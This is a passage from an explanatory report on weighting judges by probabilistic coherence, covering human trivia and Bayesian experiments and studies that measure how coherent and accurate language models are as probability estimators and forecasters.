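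Heavier penalties reduced the average error, but weighting did worse than the plain average slightly more often. At β = 100, a group in effect follows its most coherent members, who are often certain. If the plain average gives 0.6 to a true statement, its error is 0.4. Following someone who is certain makes the error 0 if that person is right and 1 if wrong. The students who were certain and coherent were usually right, so following them reduced the error on average.

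These win rates are less conclusive than they look. A group of 100 drawn from 30 students will typically include about 29 of them, most of them several times. The 1,000 repetitions show that weighting reliably helped these students on these topics, but not how often it would help a new group of people. The comparison between spaced and grouped questions has a similar weakness, since different students took part in each condition, with only 30 in one and 28 in the other.

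### Weights from other questions

Other-question incoherence was a much poorer guide. In the spaced condition it reduced the error only slightly, and the effect was erratic for groups of 5 to 20. In the grouped condition it produced almost no reliable improvement. Collins and colleagues conclude that using it on such questions offers little benefit but also carries little risk.

Same-question weights can succeed where other-question weights fail. Suppose Fay knows the answers on 30 of the 60 topics and Gil knows them on the other 30. Each has an error of 0 and an ι of 0 on the topics they know, and an error of 0.5 and an ι of 0.2 on the rest. Exactly one of them knows the answer to any given question, so their plain average always has an error of 0.25.

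With same-question incoherence and β = 10, the exponential function gives whichever of Fay and Gil knows the topic a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.135, and the error falls to 0.06. With other-question incoherence, the error stays at about 0.25. Fay and Gil know different topics but about equally much overall, so averaging over topics gives each an ι of about 0.1 and nearly equal weights.

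Other-question weights would do better if some people knew more than others about everything. They might also do better within narrower subjects, so that a judge's coherence on some questions about space travel, for example, sets the judge's weight on others. Collins and colleagues suggest this for future research.

### The reanalysis of Bayesian problems

The second dataset came from Wu and colleagues (2017), who ran four experiments with 2,858 participants in total. Participants read about an imaginary island with two species of turtle, the Bayosians and the Freqosians, which look identical but differ in how often they carry certain forms of two genes.

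Half the participants learned how common each species was and how often each species carried each form of a gene. They had to estimate how common each form was overall and how likely a turtle with that form was to be a Bayosian. For example, suppose 30% of the turtles are Bayosian, and 80% of Bayosians and 20% of Freqosians carry form E. Then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of all turtles carry it, and a turtle with form E has a 0.24/0.38 = 63% chance of being Bayosian. A participant who says 80%, because that is how often Bayosians carry form E, violates Bayes' theorem. The other half of the participants had the opposite task.

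Collins and colleagues believe they were the first to apply the repair procedure to conditional probabilities, where the rules involve multiplication and division as well as addition. They repaired the conditional and unconditional estimates separately to keep the computation manageable. They treated any ι of 0.01 or less as zero, because rounding alone could make a correct answer look slightly incoherent.

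Same-question weights cut the error by up to 38.0%, with the standardized linear difference at β = 10 and groups of 100. Weighting beat the plain average in most draws under every function. Collins and colleagues consider the gains in both datasets comparable to those from weighting judges by past performance, although they didn't test that approach on the same data.

Other-question weights were again much less effective than same-question weights, but they reduced the error in most settings, and more consistently than they had on the trivia questions. Here the "other questions" were the other half of the same problem, so a participant's ι on the conditional estimates set the weight for the unconditional ones, and vice versa. The two halves are much more closely related than a trivia question about the moon landing and one on an unrelated topic, which may explain much of the difference from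 the trivia results.

### People who answered 50% to everything

On the turtle problems, larger groups and higher values of β improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it somewhat. Among participants who had started from the frequency of each species, when β was 100, groups of 100 were noticeably less accurate than groups of 25, though still more accurate than a plain average.

Collins and colleagues found that the increase in size had produced slightly more groups with an error below 0.05, but many more with an error between 0.20 and 0.25. They traced the larger errors to four participants who had answered 0.50 to every question. Those answers satisfy Bayes' theorem, since 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, so the participants were perfectly coherent, but their mean absolute error was about 0.25.

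Four people out of 2,858 did this much damage because, at β = 100, exponential weighting gives a perfectly coherent person as much weight as 148 people with an ι of 0.05. Someone who tries the calculation and makes a small slip therefore gets almost no weight compared with someone who doesn't try and answers 0.50 throughout. Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who does this. If one participant in 350 does, a random group of 25 has about a 7% chance of including one, and a group of 100 has about a 25% chance.

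Judges who answer 0.5 to every part of a Bayesian problem are coherent, but only incidentally. The trivia questions partly guarded against this, because answering 0.5 to A, B and "A or B" breaks the addition rule. Collins and colleagues suggest excluding people who give the same answer to everything, but they doubt that this would be enough. Answering 0.5 can also be an honest report of ignorance, in which case the fault lies in giving that answer a large weight.

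### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues give two explanations for the gains. In the causal explanation, people reach the right answer by applying the same rules that define coherence. In the turtle problems, for example, a participant who uses Bayes' theorem correctly will be both coherent and accurate, and one who doesn't will usually be neither.

In the diagnostic route, coherence is only a sign of knowledge, as it was for the students who knew that Armstrong was the first person on the moon.

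Most real tasks probably require both knowledge of the subject and the skill to combine different pieces of it, as forecasting does. A student who is certain about Armstrong but unsure about Aldrin can use the rules of probability to work out the second answer from the first. A biologist who had lived on a real Turtle Island might simply know how common each gene was.

The two routes lead to opposite advice about how to ask the questions. If accuracy depends on applying the rules, the questions should make the rules easy to apply, for example by putting related items side by side. If coherence is only a symptom of knowledge, that help hides who knows the answers, because ignorant people can then be consistent too. In that case, Collins and colleagues recommend spacing the questions out, so that people who don't know the answers are likely to contradict themselves.

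Suppose 10 of 30 students know an answer. Those 10 will be coherent whether the related statements appear together or far apart. If the statements appear together, perhaps 10 of the other 20 notice the connection and adjust their numbers to fit, so only half of the coherent students know the answer. If 60 topics separate the statements, perhaps 3 of the 20 are coherent by luck, so 10 of the 13 coherent students know the answer. Spacing the statements makes coherence a better sign of who knows the answer, though it doesn't make anyone more accurate.

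The evidence fits this account. The gains were larger with spaced questions, and weights based on other questions were more reliable on the turtle problems, which all required the same skill. But Collins and colleagues devised the account partly to explain these results, so the results are not an independent test of it. Trivia and turtle questions also differ in many ways besides the route.

The causal route is also less useful than a 38% gain suggests. Participants had all the figures needed to calculate the correct answers, so the experimenters could have used Bayes' theorem instead of a panel. The 2018 and 2020 analyst studies used similar problems. A large gain on such problems shows that coherence can identify people who reason correctly from given numbers. The trivia results, where the best gain was 21.4%, are a closer comparison for questions where nobody has the numbers.

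### Studies that found no connection

Earlier research had given little reason to expect a gain from weighting judges by coherence. George Wright and colleagues compared coherence with accuracy in several studies between 1987 and 1994, across different tasks and levels of expertise, and found no consistent correlation. By 1994 they had concluded that differences in coherence between people might not predict differences in accuracy.

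Collins and colleagues consider that conclusion premature, first because the studies had too few participants. By the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), a study needs about 85 people to detect a correlation of 0.3 and almost 200 to detect a correlation of 0.2.

The second reason is that Wright and colleagues measured accuracy and coherence in ways that didn't match. Their accuracy score squared each error, so errors in opposite directions added up, while their coherence score averaged the raw errors, so errors in opposite directions canceled out. Suppose a judge's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1.2 on half the topics and 0.8 on the other half. The average total is exactly 1, so the judge would get the same coherence score as someone whose probabilities always add up to 1. An accuracy score based on squares would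 still penalize all the errors in those answers.

These objections weaken the early studies as evidence against a connection, but they aren't evidence for one. The student data on the other side also come from too few people to settle whether people who are more coherent in general are more accurate in general. With 30 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.5 or larger.

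Later studies have given mixed results. Collins and colleagues cite positive correlations from Weiss and colleagues (2009), from Weaver and Stewart (2012), and from Tsai and Kirlik (2012), who used predictions about baseball. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker, Chen and colleagues (2017) judge that most studies show weak connections, including Weaver and Stewart's, which Collins and colleagues count as support. They allow that the work of Weiss and colleagues may be an exception.

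Mellers and colleagues add that the loose connection between coherence and accuracy can become tighter under the right conditions. In some forecasting studies, people took coherence tests before making their forecasts. Weighting people by their test scores, a form of other-question weighting, made the group's forecast more accurate. According to Collins and colleagues, the same paper found that superforecasters, the 2% of participants with the best accuracy in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. Because this compares an extreme group with everyone else, the result would be the same even if coherence were of little use for ranking the other 98%.

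The weak correlations and the gains from weighting can both be real. Wright and colleagues tested whether more coherent people are more accurate, but same-question weighting needs only that a person's coherent answers on a topic tend to be better than other people's incoherent answers on that topic. In the example of Fay and Gil, same-question weights would cut their error by three quarters, even though the two are equally coherent and equally accurate overall and a study comparing them would find no link between coherence and accuracy.

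### When the gains appeared

Weighting helps only when judges differ in coherence, as the formula for the gain implies, and the human judges differed widely. Much of the benefit came from removing the influence of the least coherent people. Collins and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a simpler method that keeps only the judges who are perfectly or almost perfectly coherent. They report that in the 2020 study with Bayesian problems, weighting performed best when the pool had a small number of mainly coherent judges.

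Weighting judges by coherence helps only if differences in coherence come from differences in knowledge or skill. In these experiments, that depended on how hard it was to be coherent without knowledge or skill. Spacing the questions apart was one way to make it hard. Another is to ask the same question twice. Miller and Steyvers (2017) found that giving more weight to people whose answers stayed the same improved a group's ordering of items. Someone who guesses at random is unlikely to give the same answer twice, but someone who always answers 50% will.

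Bennett and colleagues (2018) let judges choose which questions to answer, and the group became more accurate. Judges who have no idea can then abstain instead of answering 50%, which removes one source of coherence that doesn't reflect knowledge. This doesn't help with judges who are confident and wrong, since they have no reason to abstain.

Such false experts were rare enough among the students for weighting to work, because answers that were both coherent and certain were most often correct. Weighting may work less well in political forecasting. Collins and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) when they warn that a pool may include experts who are overconfident about the wrong answer. Spacing out the questions doesn't reveal false experts, because a person who is sure that Aldrin was first will still be sure of it 60 topics later.

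## How coherent current language models are

The people in the experiments differed widely in coherence, but the best language models seem to follow the simplest rules of probability so consistently that coherence weights would barely distinguish between them. When GPT-5 estimated the chances of two rival candidates in the same state, its estimates added up to 1 almost every time. Models are less consistent when they have to infer a hidden fact before answering. On such questions, the least consistent of seven recent models was about four and a half times as inconsistent as the most consistent one.

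### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

For all four models, the sums that should be zero for a coherent judge were not, and they deviated in the same pattern as people's. Sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones were near zero on average, while sums with extra added terms were too high. A pull toward 50% would produce this pattern. For example, a judge whose underlying beliefs are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 is coherent, because 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. If each stated number moves a tenth of the way toward 0.5, the judge gives 0.32, 0.23 and 0.50, and the sum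 is 0.05.

Zhu and Griffiths favor a theory in which a judge estimates each probability by combining a limited number of mental samples with a starting guess of around 50%. The more samples a judge draws, the less the starting guess affects the estimate. If the theory is right, more coherent judges should also make better estimates. In both model families, the larger model deviated less from zero, the value for full coherence, but no model reached it.

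Larger models did not do better on every rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 finding by Fluri and colleagues that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, although it did better on other consistency checks.

By the time of GPT-5, some kinds of incoherence had nearly disappeared. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with 553 people who had judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning certain states in 2020 for an earlier study. For each participant, they gave GPT-5 the person's age, gender, education and home state, then asked it the same 78 questions. The sum of the two candidates' probabilities in a state differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. People rated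 "A and B" as more likely than A or B alone in 58.5% of their judgments about such combinations, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.

The near-perfect totals overstate how coherent GPT-5 would be if it answered each question alone. The researchers kept its last seven questions and answers in view to imitate human working memory. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 could see all its earlier single-state answers each time it gave another. It also gave some probabilities near 0 and 1, with Trump about 84 percentage points ahead in Montana, and such probabilities limit how much answers can contradict each other.

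### Reasoning through a hidden fact

Potash sent every question in its own call, so no model could see its other answers, and tested a more demanding rule, the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_{z} P(z)\, P(X \mid z)$$

X is the event, and z stands for the possible states of something the model must infer from records. The law requires the probability of X to equal the average of its probabilities in each state, weighted by the probability of that state.

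In one item, the model has to judge whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. It is told that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, that 65% of sources are careful, and that claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. It also gets the track records of three sources. Two of them now report that the plant will stay open, and one reports that it will close.

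The hidden fact is whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. In five calls, Potash asks for the probability that the plant will close, that the Gazette is careful, that it is careless, that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful, and that the plant will close if it is careless. The correct answers, in that order, are 0.307, 0.258, 0.742, 0.114 and 0.374. They satisfy the law of total probability, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

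The residual is the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its replies to the component questions. Potash measures it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that stretches out differences close to 0% and 100%, so that moving from 2% to 3% counts about as much as moving from 50% to 60%. If a model's direct answer is 50% and its components imply 52.5%, the residual is 0.1.

The residual shows when a model's answers conflict, but not which answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets everything right about the plant except that it puts the Gazette's chances of being careful and careless at 0.5 each. Its components then imply 0.244 and the residual is 0.32, even though its direct answer of 0.307 is correct. If it instead gets the components right but answers 0.40 directly, the residual is 0.41 and the direct answer is the mistake.

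All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The hidden-fact test used 90 items of three kinds: reports from sources of uncertain reliability, inspection logs for faulty machines, and factual claims with several linked parts, rewritten with invented names so that no model could answer from memory. Some versions gave every number, while others used only words such as "usually", which the model had to turn into numbers. Potash generated all the items from known probabilities, so each question has an exact correct answer.

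### Noise and persistent incoherence

A model can contradict itself because its answers change with the wording of a question, or because its judgments conflict regardless of wording. To tell these causes apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that".

Suppose one model's residuals on a question are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 in the three wordings, and another's are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.3. The average absolute size is 0.33 for both. The first model's residuals average zero, so asking several times and averaging would remove the conflict, but this wouldn't help with the second model, whose residuals average 0.33.

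Across n questions, the persistent residual is the square root of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{r}_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average residual on question i over the three wordings and σ², the square of the rewording noise, is the variance between wordings. An average of three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so the formula subtracts it. If the result is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

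The table gives the results in log-odds. The last column is the average gap between a model's direct answer and the correct probability.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
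| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, only nine of the 21 pairs of models differ significantly in their mean residual, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are not one of those pairs. The test therefore distinguishes the top of the list from the bottom, but it doesn't reliably order all seven models.

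GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while Gemini's persist. DeepSeek has a median residual of only 0.013 but is consistently far off on a few questions. The persistent residual squares each question's residual, so a few large ones can push it above the mean residual, as they do for DeepSeek.

The seven models did very well on simple checks. Their probabilities for the possible states of the hidden fact added up to 1, with a median error of 0.02 or less for every model. They also did well on a causal question about batteries. In one example, 59.8% of the batteries that technicians had charged slowly kept most of their capacity, but technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from the better production line. If they had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been 52.6%. The models nearly always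 adjusted for this difference consistently, though DeepSeek and GLM each gave the raw rate for the treated batteries once, on the same item.

The models differed mainly on the harder items. On the machine-fault and source-reliability items, which gave every number, no model had a mean residual above 0.055. On the multi-part claims, whose evidence was given only in words, the mean residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Opus, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Comparing strong models on easy identities will therefore show almost no difference in coherence.

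Longer reasoning didn't go with greater coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek, in third place, used about 16,900. Potash also compared the three wordings of a single question and found that the wording that drew more reasoning got neither more nor less coherent answers.

### Do large residuals mean large errors?

Within every model, questions with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation between residual and error, which is 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the model, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for answers with a residual above 0.5 as for answers with a residual of 0.1 or less. Opus had only four answers in the higher group and GPT-6.1 Sol only two, so the ratios for those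 models are rough.

Part of this connection is arithmetic. If the direct and implied answers are 0.5 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.5, just as a judge's ι sets a minimum for that judge's total error.

The correlations compare one model's answers to different questions. A hard question can raise both the residual and the error, so a user could reasonably treat a model's high-residual answers with caution. Same-question weighting instead compares several models on one question, so the difficulty is the same for all of them. Potash doesn't report whether the model with the largest residual on a question also tends to have the largest error on it.

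The residual also doesn't show which of a model's answers to trust. On questions where a model's residual was above 0.5, its implied answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all the questions, each model's implied answer was closer less than half the time, so replacing direct answers with implied ones would not have been a good general policy. The repair theorem doesn't cover such a replacement, because repair adjusts all the related answers and guarantees only a lower total penalty.

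### What weighting would do to the seven models

Potash didn't weight the models. The figures below are this report's own rough calculation from the published averages, which substitutes each model's mean residual for ι in the exponential function and then takes the weighted average of the seven errors in the table.

With equal weights, the mean error is 0.457. At β = 1, the weights range from 0.92 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.69 for Haiku, and the mean error falls 1.4%, to 0.451. The formula for the gain implies a small improvement like this when weights are nearly equal. At β = 10, the weights range from 0.45 to 0.02, and the mean error falls 13%, to 0.397. Rank weights would reduce the mean error to about 0.41 even at β = 1.

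GPT-6.1 Sol alone has an error of 0.34, lower than any of these weightings. Leaving out Gemini and weighting the other six models equally would give an error of 0.412, achieving most of the improvement at β = 10. Gemini's error is 0.73 and GLM's is 0.41, but the two get almost the same weight, so the residual gives no reason to leave out Gemini rather than GLM.

The persistent residual would separate those two models, but it ranks the others less accurately than the mean residual does. DeepSeek has the second-smallest error of the seven models but the fifth-smallest persistent residual. Across all seven, the rank correlation with error is 0.68 for the persistent residual and 0.79 for the mean residual.

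Even the 0.79 correlation is fragile, because with only seven models, a small difference between two of them can change it noticeably. To three decimal places, Gemini's mean residual is 0.255 and GLM's is 0.260, a difference of 0.005 log-odds. If their order were reversed, the correlation would be 0.89, and if the two were tied, it would be 0.85.

The improvement at β = 10 also depends on the unit of measurement. In probabilities instead of log-odds, the mean residuals run from 0.015 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.061 for Haiku, and weighting by them at β = 10 reduces the mean error only to 0.449. The true ι would usually be smaller than these residuals, because ι measures the smallest change that makes a set of answers coherent, and changing the direct answer to match the implied one is only one way to do that. A value of β taken from the human experiments could therefore have almost no effect on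 models like these.

All these figures are averages of the models' separate errors, not the error of one pooled answer. The correct answers are usually probabilities such as 0.307, so pooling could cancel some of the errors, and heavy weighting would lose part of that gain. Calculating the net effect would require the models' individual answers.

The items also favor the method because a judge can solve them, like the turtle problems, by applying the rules of probability. The link between coherence and accuracy might be weaker for questions that require other knowledge, such as forecasts.

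### Simple rules can still fail

The models did well on the simple checks in these tests partly because they were strong and could reason before answering. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two other systems. TypeSafe's Jev returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary open-weights language model, which they ran with its reasoning switched off.

Researchers took 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In separate requests, they asked Jev and Qwen whether a given label was correct and whether it was not correct. A coherent model's two probabilities would add up to 1. Jev's total was off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's was off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the researchers instead used the probability it assigned to "yes" or "no" as its next word.

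The two ways of questioning Qwen also produced opposite mistakes. The next-word probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The written probabilities favored "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10. So a coherence score depends on both the model and the method used to get probabilities from it, and two models' scores are comparable only if the method is the same.

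Satisfying one rule didn't guarantee satisfying another. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, an excess of about 0.047 per label. Repeating identical requests changed Jev's answers only slightly, and this noise could explain a miss of about 0.013, a fifth of the 0.064 observed.

A model can also pass a coherence check just because it is nearly always confident. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking how likely its own answers were to be correct, and its stated confidence was nearly always close to 1. This satisfies the rule for combining two steps of a question, since 1 × 1 = 1. But the model was also close to 100% confident in several different answers to the same question, so its confidence across those answers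 added up to more than 1, by about 5 on average.

The researchers then measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed. Measured this way, the model's confidence fell on 31% of two-part questions when it was given the answer to the first part, compared with 4.9% for its stated confidence. Confidence shouldn't fall in this case, because "Where was the author of this novel born?" can't be easier than the same question with the author's name supplied.

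The 31% probably includes some chance results. If a model's underlying probability of giving its most common answer were 70% for both versions, counts from 16 tries would still break the rule in roughly four cases out of ten. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the noise, as Potash did.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule fixes how far a judge's probabilities should move when new evidence arrives. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence x, it requires

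$$\log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the change that the evidence causes, and the right side is the change it should cause. Imran and colleagues measured both from the probabilities that models assign to words. In one example, the speaker's favorite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

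Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between the two sides was positive for every model. It rose steadily with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Llama and Qwen models tested.

All the models updated too little. On average, the largest Qwen model moved only 48% as far as it should have, so evidence that favored Austen over Shakespeare by four to one would shift its odds by a factor of only about two. The correlation doesn't reflect this error, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues think a difference in measures may explain why Fluri and colleagues saw no improvement in GPT-4. The models Imran and colleagues tested had at most about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, so the results don't show how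 well the strongest current systems update.

Newer models can be hard to test because they answer with near certainty. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite, meaning the model treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the model believed beforehand, so the test can't show whether the model takes its earlier beliefs into account.

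Training can also make models consistent in particular ways. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models that learned to imitate an assistant following Bayes' rule gave the same answers regardless of the order in which they received evidence.

### Separate calls and spaced questions

In the human experiments, coherence was a better sign of knowledge when other topics separated the related questions. The closest equivalent for a model is to send each question in its own call. This separates the questions more completely, because a person may remember an earlier answer, while a model in a new call has no record of it.

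Andrews and Sarkar found that the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, depends heavily on which questions are asked together. They asked it for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return. The model was measurably incoherent when asked about one event per call, but its incoherence fell almost to what rounding alone would produce when it was asked about all 14 in one call. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but asking about two more loosely related events together increased it.

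Jev's average miss stayed at 0.064 when Li and colleagues put all ten questions about an item into a single request. A firm that compares Jev with a language model this way could therefore rank them in the wrong order, because the language model can adjust its numbers to fit each other and Jev apparently doesn't.

Putting questions to a model in separate calls may still reveal less than spacing them out does for people, whose repeated guesses tend to conflict. Repeating a question won't reveal that a model is guessing if it gives the same guess every time, and GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five passes for 95% of the questions.

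Changing the wording tests a model's coherence harder than repeating the question. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes increased incoherence, including one that mentioned only having had coffee that morning. One of the largest increases came from a note that gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If such a note pulls the answers for an event and for its complement toward 70%, the two must add up to more than 1. A model that relies on the stock's history and ignores the note would stay coherent, so adding notes like this might distinguish well-founded answers from suggestible ones better than separate calls alone.

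The grouping experiments with GPT-OSS-120B and Jev measured how the layout of the questions changes incoherence. The human results on spacing suggest it is also worth testing whether incoherence predicts a model's errors better when it is measured in separate calls than in one call.

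## Whether more consistent AI systems are more accurate

Within each of the seven models that Potash tested, answers with larger contradictions tended to have larger errors. Choosing between models depends instead on whether those that contradict themselves less also make smaller errors. Paleka and colleagues compared language models that forecast real events and found that the more consistent ones were generally more accurate, although the correlation ranged from 0.92 to −0.36 depending on the consistency rule and the questions. For AI judges that give verdicts, Feng and colleagues found correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between consistency and accuracy. In both studies, strong models may simply be better at everything, including consistency.

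### Fifteen forecasters and ten checks

Paleka and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1 gave a probability either straight away or after writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, always reasoned first. All of these models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

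The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and wrote 1,000 more from news articles. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them is usually "yes". To balance this, the researchers had a model change the details, for example by replacing Tesla in China with Ford in the United States. Another model, with internet access, looked up the answers and was wrong less than 5% of the time in their tests. Every event took place after the forecasters' training data ended, so that data could not have included the outcomes.

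For each of ten rules, the researchers built 200 sets of related questions from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news questions. They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it by changing the forecaster's prices. Moving the price of a statement from p to q earns the trader ln(q/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The best trade moves these prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first price and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 and loses 0.0861. The profit is about 0.010 either way. For any event A and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

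$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{P(A)\,(1 - P(\text{not }A))} + \sqrt{(1 - P(A))\,P(\text{not }A)}\right)$$

The researchers counted a set of answers as a failure if the profit was 0.01 or more, so this example only just fails.

For each of the ten rules, the table gives the correlation across forecasters between average profit under that rule and Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows how often o1-mini failed each check on the news questions.

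| Check | Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 52% |
| Paraphrase | A and its rewording get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 18% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 57% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
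| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 66% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 45% |
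| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Consistency with the two rules about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, with correlations of at least 0.71 on both sets of questions. For negation, the simplest rule, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. Potash tested the seven models on the expected evidence rule, which is the law of total probability, but here consistency with that rule barely predicted which forecasters were accurate.

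The pattern may arise because some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. That forecaster would pass seven of the ten checks, failing only the two conditional rules and the "but" rule. For example, one conditional rule requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three rules this forecaster fails have the three highest correlations in the table. On the forecasting-site questions, the conditional rules still have the highest correlations, though the "but" rule doesn't fit the explanation.

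The correlations also depend on how inconsistency is measured. A second measure divides the size of a contradiction by the noise expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running simulations. With this measure, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66, and the correlation for expected evidence on the forecasting-site questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77.

### What so few forecasters can show

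Before calculating the correlations, Paleka and colleagues removed any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This excluded the smallest Llama model answering without written reasoning, so at most 14 forecasters remained. They applied the filter because a model that is both inaccurate and inconsistent would raise the correlation. But the filter requires the correct answers, so someone ranking models without them couldn't use it, and a bad forecaster that happened to be coherent would stay in the ranking.

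With 14 forecasters, the combined correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.87, and the 0.49 with one from slightly below zero to 0.81. The conditional check's correlations are more certain, with ranges of about 0.76 to 0.97 for the 0.92 and 0.29 to 0.90 for the 0.71. All these ranges are probably too narrow, because some forecasters are the same model with a different prompt or in a different size. The 0.92 is also probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of 20 uncertain correlations.

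The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, but the same forecasters answered both, so this doesn't show that it would do well with other models. Paleka and colleagues say that their selection of forecasters was limited and that the trends may not apply to future ones.

### Consistency and general knowledge

Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency.

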